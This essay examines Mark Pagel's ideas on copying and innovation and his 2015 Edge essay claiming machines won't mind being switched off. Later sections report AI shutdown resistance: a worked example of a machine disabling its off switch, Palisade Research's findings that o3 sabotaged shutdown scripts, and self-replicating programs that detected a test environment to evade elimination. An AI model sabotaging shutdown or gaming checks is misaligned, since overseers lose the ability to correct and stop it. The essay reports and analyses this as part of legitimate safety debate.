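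Pagel's later writing largely agrees. In the Engelsberg essay he explains the simple technology of isolated peoples in the Amazon by their having few others to copy, and not by any lack of intelligence. He attributes the recent acceleration of technology to better connections and to the growing number of ideas that people can combine. He no longer presents the internet mainly as a threat, and hopes that sharing ideas will help with climate change and resistant infections. (By then he had also expressed the hope that machines would be inventive where humans are not.)

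The worry about docile copiers therefore has little support. In the talk, Pagel said that copiers were probably doing better than ever "in the cold calculus of evolution by natural selection". That would mean they were leaving more descendants, but he gave no evidence of this. Social media were also less than a generation old, so if they were making people less inventive, the cause would be habits, which can change much faster than genes.

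He returned to the subject in his Gifford Lectures on 23, 24, 28 and 29 October 2019. According to the abstracts on the University of Glasgow's page *Professor Mark Pagel*, he argued in the first lecture that language has mattered more to human success than genes have. In the second, "The evolution of creativity: you're not as clever as you think", he restated the case against human inventiveness with the example of a pencil, which looks simple but combines many technologies. He also asked how societies could promote innovation. The third lecture was about how people with tribal instincts manage to live among millions, and the fourth was about the future of languages and cultures.

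### Do new ideas arise at random?

In "Infinite Stupidity", Pagel also suggested, more speculatively, that people produce new ideas almost at random. His case for copying doesn't depend on this, since copying a good spear is useful however its maker came up with it. He reasoned by analogy with evolution, which needs a source of variety as well as a way of sorting it. In genes, that source is random mutation. Nobody 200,000 years ago could have foreseen microwave ovens, and random attempts may be the best way to explore the unknown. He suggested that ideas feel purposeful because the subconscious has already thrown out most of the bad ones.

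A commenter in *There is nothing like "intelligence", only an evolution is going on*, an online discussion of the talk, objected that nobody designs a computer by randomly rearranging the transistors of the last one, because it would take far too long. How long random changes take depends on the problem. A machine might have 100 switches, half of them set wrongly. If each correct switch makes it run a little better, someone who flips switches at random and keeps the improvements will need about 450 tries, compared with 50 for someone who knows which switches are wrong. But if the machine does nothing until all 100 are right, there are about 10³⁰ combinations to try. Computer programs are often closer to the second case, since one wrong line can stop the whole program.

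A programmer in the same discussion partly defended Pagel. He wrote that he spent most of his own work adapting known solutions, and that he could not rule out that his rare new ideas began more or less at random. His account supports Pagel's claim about copying better than the claim about randomness, because choosing which known solution to adapt takes knowledge.

Pagel's favourite example in the Engelsberg essay is Thomas Edison, who, in Pagel's telling, tested 6,000 plant materials for a light-bulb filament before settling by accident on carbonised cotton thread. In fact, Edison had a working lamp with a cotton filament in 1879, and his search through plant fibres came afterwards and led him to bamboo. That search involved a great deal of trial and error, but he was trying to improve something he already knew would work.

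## How he came to write about AI for Edge, and what he argued

In January 2012, "Infinite Stupidity", Pagel's talk on copying, led the front page of Edge. The journalist John Naughton, who was profiling the site's founder, John Brockman, for *The Observer*, called the piece extraordinary (Naughton, 2012). Brockman, a New York literary agent known for getting scientists very large advances, described Edge as the continuation of a failed art experiment by his friend James Lee Byars. Byars had planned to lock the world's 100 most brilliant minds in a room and have them question each other, but 70 of them hung up when he phoned.

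Brockman's online group, Edge, had 660 members by 2012, counting those who had died. People joined by recommendation, and Brockman said that he added someone when a member like Steven Pinker, Brian Eno, Martin Rees or Richard Dawkins told him to. He couldn't recall ever saying no. Naughton lists Pagel among the members but doesn't say who recommended him. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson joked in *Edging in* that he had spent years with his nose against the glass before Edge first invited him to answer a question. An invitation therefore reflected a person's reputation and didn't require much knowledge of that year's subject.

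### The annual questions

Brockman asked the annual question on the anniversary of the site's launch. The answers later became a book, as the biologist Jerry Coyne explains in *2017 Edge Question* (Why Evolution Is True, 2017).

Pagel answered Edge's annual question every year from 2007 to 2011. In *The Limits of Democracy* (2007) he was optimistic that people were beginning to see those limits, and in *We Differ More Than We Thought* (2008) he had changed his mind about how much human populations differ genetically. *We Are Learning to Make Phenotypes* (2009) predicted that reprogrammed cells would let people regrow limbs. In 2010 he denied that the internet was changing the way anyone thinks, and in *Knowledge* (2011) he recommended treating all knowledge as a hypothesis. Edge doesn't list him as a contributor for 2012, 2013 or 2014, but he returned in 2015 and is listed for 2016 and 2018.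 Brockman ended the series in 2018, saying that after twenty years he had run out of questions.

The 2010 answer is the closest to what he later wrote about AI. In it he distinguished the brain's way of thinking, which he thought natural selection had largely fixed, from its appetites, which spur people to act. His argument about machines depends on a similar distinction between thinking and wanting.

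### The essay of 2015

Brockman's introduction to the 2015 question on thinking machines, reprinted in Gizmodo's *Edge Asks The Intellects*, mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of superintelligence and Stephen Hawking's warning that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. More than 180 people replied. In *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, counted only 32 argumentative essays by computer scientists and software engineers. Most of the contributors, like Pagel, were writing outside their own field.

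*Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* (Pagel, 2015) is an invited opinion piece of about 700 words that cites no research. The book version shortened the title to "They'll Do More Good Than Harm". Pagel begins by rejecting Hawking's warning and the talk of existential threats, apparently in response to Brockman's introduction.

He argues that living things want to stay alive, a drive he calls self-interest, because they descend from ancestors that survived and reproduced. Machines have no such ancestry, so computers "don't mind, much less worry, about being switched off". Greater intelligence wouldn't change that, because aspiration isn't a necessary part of intelligence. People have both because they evolved in competition with others. He concludes that thinking machines are neither for us nor against us, and that when one does harm, the people who made it or use it are to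 blame.

The computer scientist Joscha Bach made nearly the same argument in Edge that year. In the passage that MIRI quotes, he calls intelligence a toolbox for reaching a given goal and attributes the human desire for power and self-preservation to primate evolution. The computer designer Danny Hillis disagreed, pointing out that people set up governments and corporations to serve the common good, and that these developed goals of their own. His example is awkward for Pagel, because corporations did not inherit a will to survive from ancestors. Pagel could answer that corporations are made up of evolved people and take on their interests.

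Pagel's conclusion also conflates who is to blame for a danger with how great the danger is. If a nuclear reactor melts down because of a bad design, the designers are at fault, but the people living nearby still have to leave. Pagel himself notes that some viruses do unspeakable things to humans without any intelligence. Viruses don't mind or worry about anything either, so machines' lack of feeling is little reassurance.

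### Machines that compete for electricity

Pagel allowed one exception. Machines might become self-interested, and eventually as capable of terrible acts as people are, if they had to compete for resources such as electricity or petrol to survive and could alter their behaviour. He thought this wouldn't happen suddenly and that humans would have to start the process, but he wanted them to watch for it closely.

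Suppose a warehouse has 100 robots and chargers for 80, and the owner scraps the robots that run out of power most often and replaces them with copies of the rest. Robots that happen to leave work early to charge will be copied more. After enough rounds, most robots will do this, although nobody programmed them to try to survive. Pagel's wording doesn't require copying. A single robot that learns from experience might discover that guarding a charger keeps it running.

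Something similar has happened in software. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) describes an experiment by Charles Ofria, who works with computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. Ofria wanted to remove any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent, so he measured each mutant's growth in a separate test environment and eliminated the fast ones. Before long, mutants evolved that could detect the test environment and paused their growth there. They therefore passed the test, returned to the main population and took over. These programs were far too simple to have intentions, which supports Pagel's view that self-interest has nothing to do with intelligence. The experiment also suggests that watching for self-interest may be harder than he assumed.

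Other contributors to Edge's collection *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) discussed the same condition. The psychologists Jessica Tracy and Kristin Laurin imagined machines that controlled their own supply of electricity and bandwidth. The machines that survived would be those with a goal of increasing their own efficiency, and the most successful would form alliances. Because machines can read each other's contents directly, Tracy and Laurin expected any self that developed to be collective, rather like an ant colony, and hoped it might bring empathy for humans. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whose answer MIRI also excerpts, thought the dangerous step was letting machines reproduce with autonomy and resources. He thought this was easy to prevent, since engineers limit the resources of new systems every day.

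### Staying on to finish a task

The main objection to Pagel's essay was already in print when he wrote it. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to protect itself, because it can't achieve the goal if it is turned off. He argued that it also has reason to acquire resources and keep its goal unchanged, since both help with nearly any goal. Bostrom set the argument out more systematically in 2012. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates it with a robot sent to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In this argument, staying switched on is an instrumental goal, which the machine pursues only because it helps achieve another goal.

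Suppose a machine always chooses whatever gives it the best chance of finishing its job, and there is a 10% chance that someone will turn it off first. Disabling the off switch removes that risk, but takes a little time and lowers the chance of success by one percentage point. The machine has a 90% chance of finishing if it leaves the switch alone and a 99% chance if it disables it, so it will disable the switch whether or not it cares about being shut down.

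Pagel doesn't consider this possibility. He treats survival only as something a creature wants for its own sake, but the objection doesn't depend on that desire. Still, a machine with a goal would resist a shutdown only if it could recognise that one was coming and had some means of preventing it. A chess program plays better than any human but never defends its power supply, because it can only make moves on the board. Most machines in 2015 had similar limits, which may be why his view seemed like common sense.

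Designers can also reduce a machine's incentive to resist being switched off. In "The Off-Switch Game" (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues showed that a machine that is unsure what its user wants has a reason to leave the switch working. If a planned action is equally likely to bring the user a benefit of 10 or a loss of 6, a machine that goes ahead regardless produces an average gain of 2. If it lets a well-informed user stop the harmful action, the average rises to 5. The advantage vanishes when the machine is certain that it is right, and shrinks when the user is a poor judge. This gives Pagel part of an answer, because resistance to shutdown depends on how people design the machine's goal. But somebody has to design it that way, so machines are not naturally safe in the way he assumed.

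### Natural selection or breeding?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023) that competition would make AI systems selfish. AI systems are much like replicators, because companies build many versions, base new ones on old ones and drop those that sell badly. Hendrycks expected the surviving systems to include some that gain influence, deceive people when it helps them and are hard to switch off. If he is right, people have already set Pagel's exception in motion through ordinary business. "Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future," an essay published in *Scientific American* a week after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, also drew warnings from evolutionary biology.

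The best reply available to Pagel comes from the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich. *The Selfish Machine* compares the development of AI with domestication. Natural selection is ruthless, but breeders choose which animals reproduce and can favour docile ones, which is how wolves became dogs. Companies and their customers want obedient software, so even fierce competition might produce obedient systems. In a popular version with the same title, Boudry (2025) writes that the crucial question about a superhuman computer is whether it evolved through natural selection. In *What Does AI Want?* he also ties deception in biology to self-interest, because the deceiver gains at the expense of the deceived. Pagel could accept all of this without changing his argument much. Boudry also keeps something like Pagel's exception, repeating in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026)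 that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

The weakness of the reply is that breeders can select only for what they can see. Barnyard grass, a weed of rice fields, has come to look like young rice because farmers pull up the plants they recognise as weeds. Ofria's mutants evolved in much the same way. If companies test whether a system is obedient, they may get one that is obedient in general or only in tests. Which they get depends on how good the tests are, and no one can work that out in advance from the theory of evolution.

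### How AI systems have behaved since

Experiments now test, more or less directly, Pagel's claim about switching machines off. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave language models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. The models could edit the file that controlled the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged it in 7 of 100. In a version of the experiment from early 2026, a model controlling a robot dog sometimes disabled the robot's shutdown button.

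Researchers disagree about why the models sabotaged the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that the sabotage disappeared when they told the models clearly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. That suggests the models resisted in order to complete their task, as Omohundro would have predicted, and put the wrong instruction first. But Palisade also found that models resisted more often when told they would never run again, which is harder to explain by the task alone.

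One possible explanation comes from Pagel's own theory of culture. He calls culture a second system of inheritance, and language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, nearly all of it by people who didn't want to die. A machine might pick up human attitudes to death this way without any evolutionary history. In 2015 Pagel considered machines that people design, but not machines that learn by imitating people. The experiments don't show that this is the cause, but his exception doesn't cover this possible way of acquiring something like self-interest.

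Pagel seems to have published nothing more on the dangers of AI since 2015, so it is unclear whether any of this has changed his mind. His essay opens with "There is no reason to believe", which seems more certain than his own 2011 advice to treat knowledge as a hypothesis.

### Driverless cars and inventive machines

In the essay, Pagel also expected groups of networked driverless cars to travel nose-to-tail at high speed, sharing information, while their passengers ate lunch or watched a film. He noted that motorways are mostly empty space because human reactions are slow. At 70 miles an hour, a driver who keeps two seconds behind the car in front leaves a gap of about 63 metres, so cars fill only about 7% of even a busy lane.

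He was right about safety. By September 2025, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had covered 127 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculated that they had been in 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same cities. But the convoys haven't arrived. Waymo's cars rely mainly on their own sensors and share the road with human drivers, so their safety record comes more from constant attention than from the cooperation between selfless machines that Pagel emphasised.

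His other forecast, that imaginative and innovative machines were "still a long long way off", was much too cautious. He looked forward to machines that could go beyond problem solving in this way because he thinks humans are not very good at it. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, which was enough for a gold medal. In 2009 Pagel had erred in the other direction, suggesting that cell reprogramming might make embryonic stem cell research unnecessary within a decade.

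In the same year, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. This weakens a possible defence of Pagel, that AI is still only solving problems that humans have posed and already know the answers to. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program and keeps the versions that score best. Pagel can't easily call that uninventive, because he believes that human inventors mostly copy, combine what they have copied and try things until something works.
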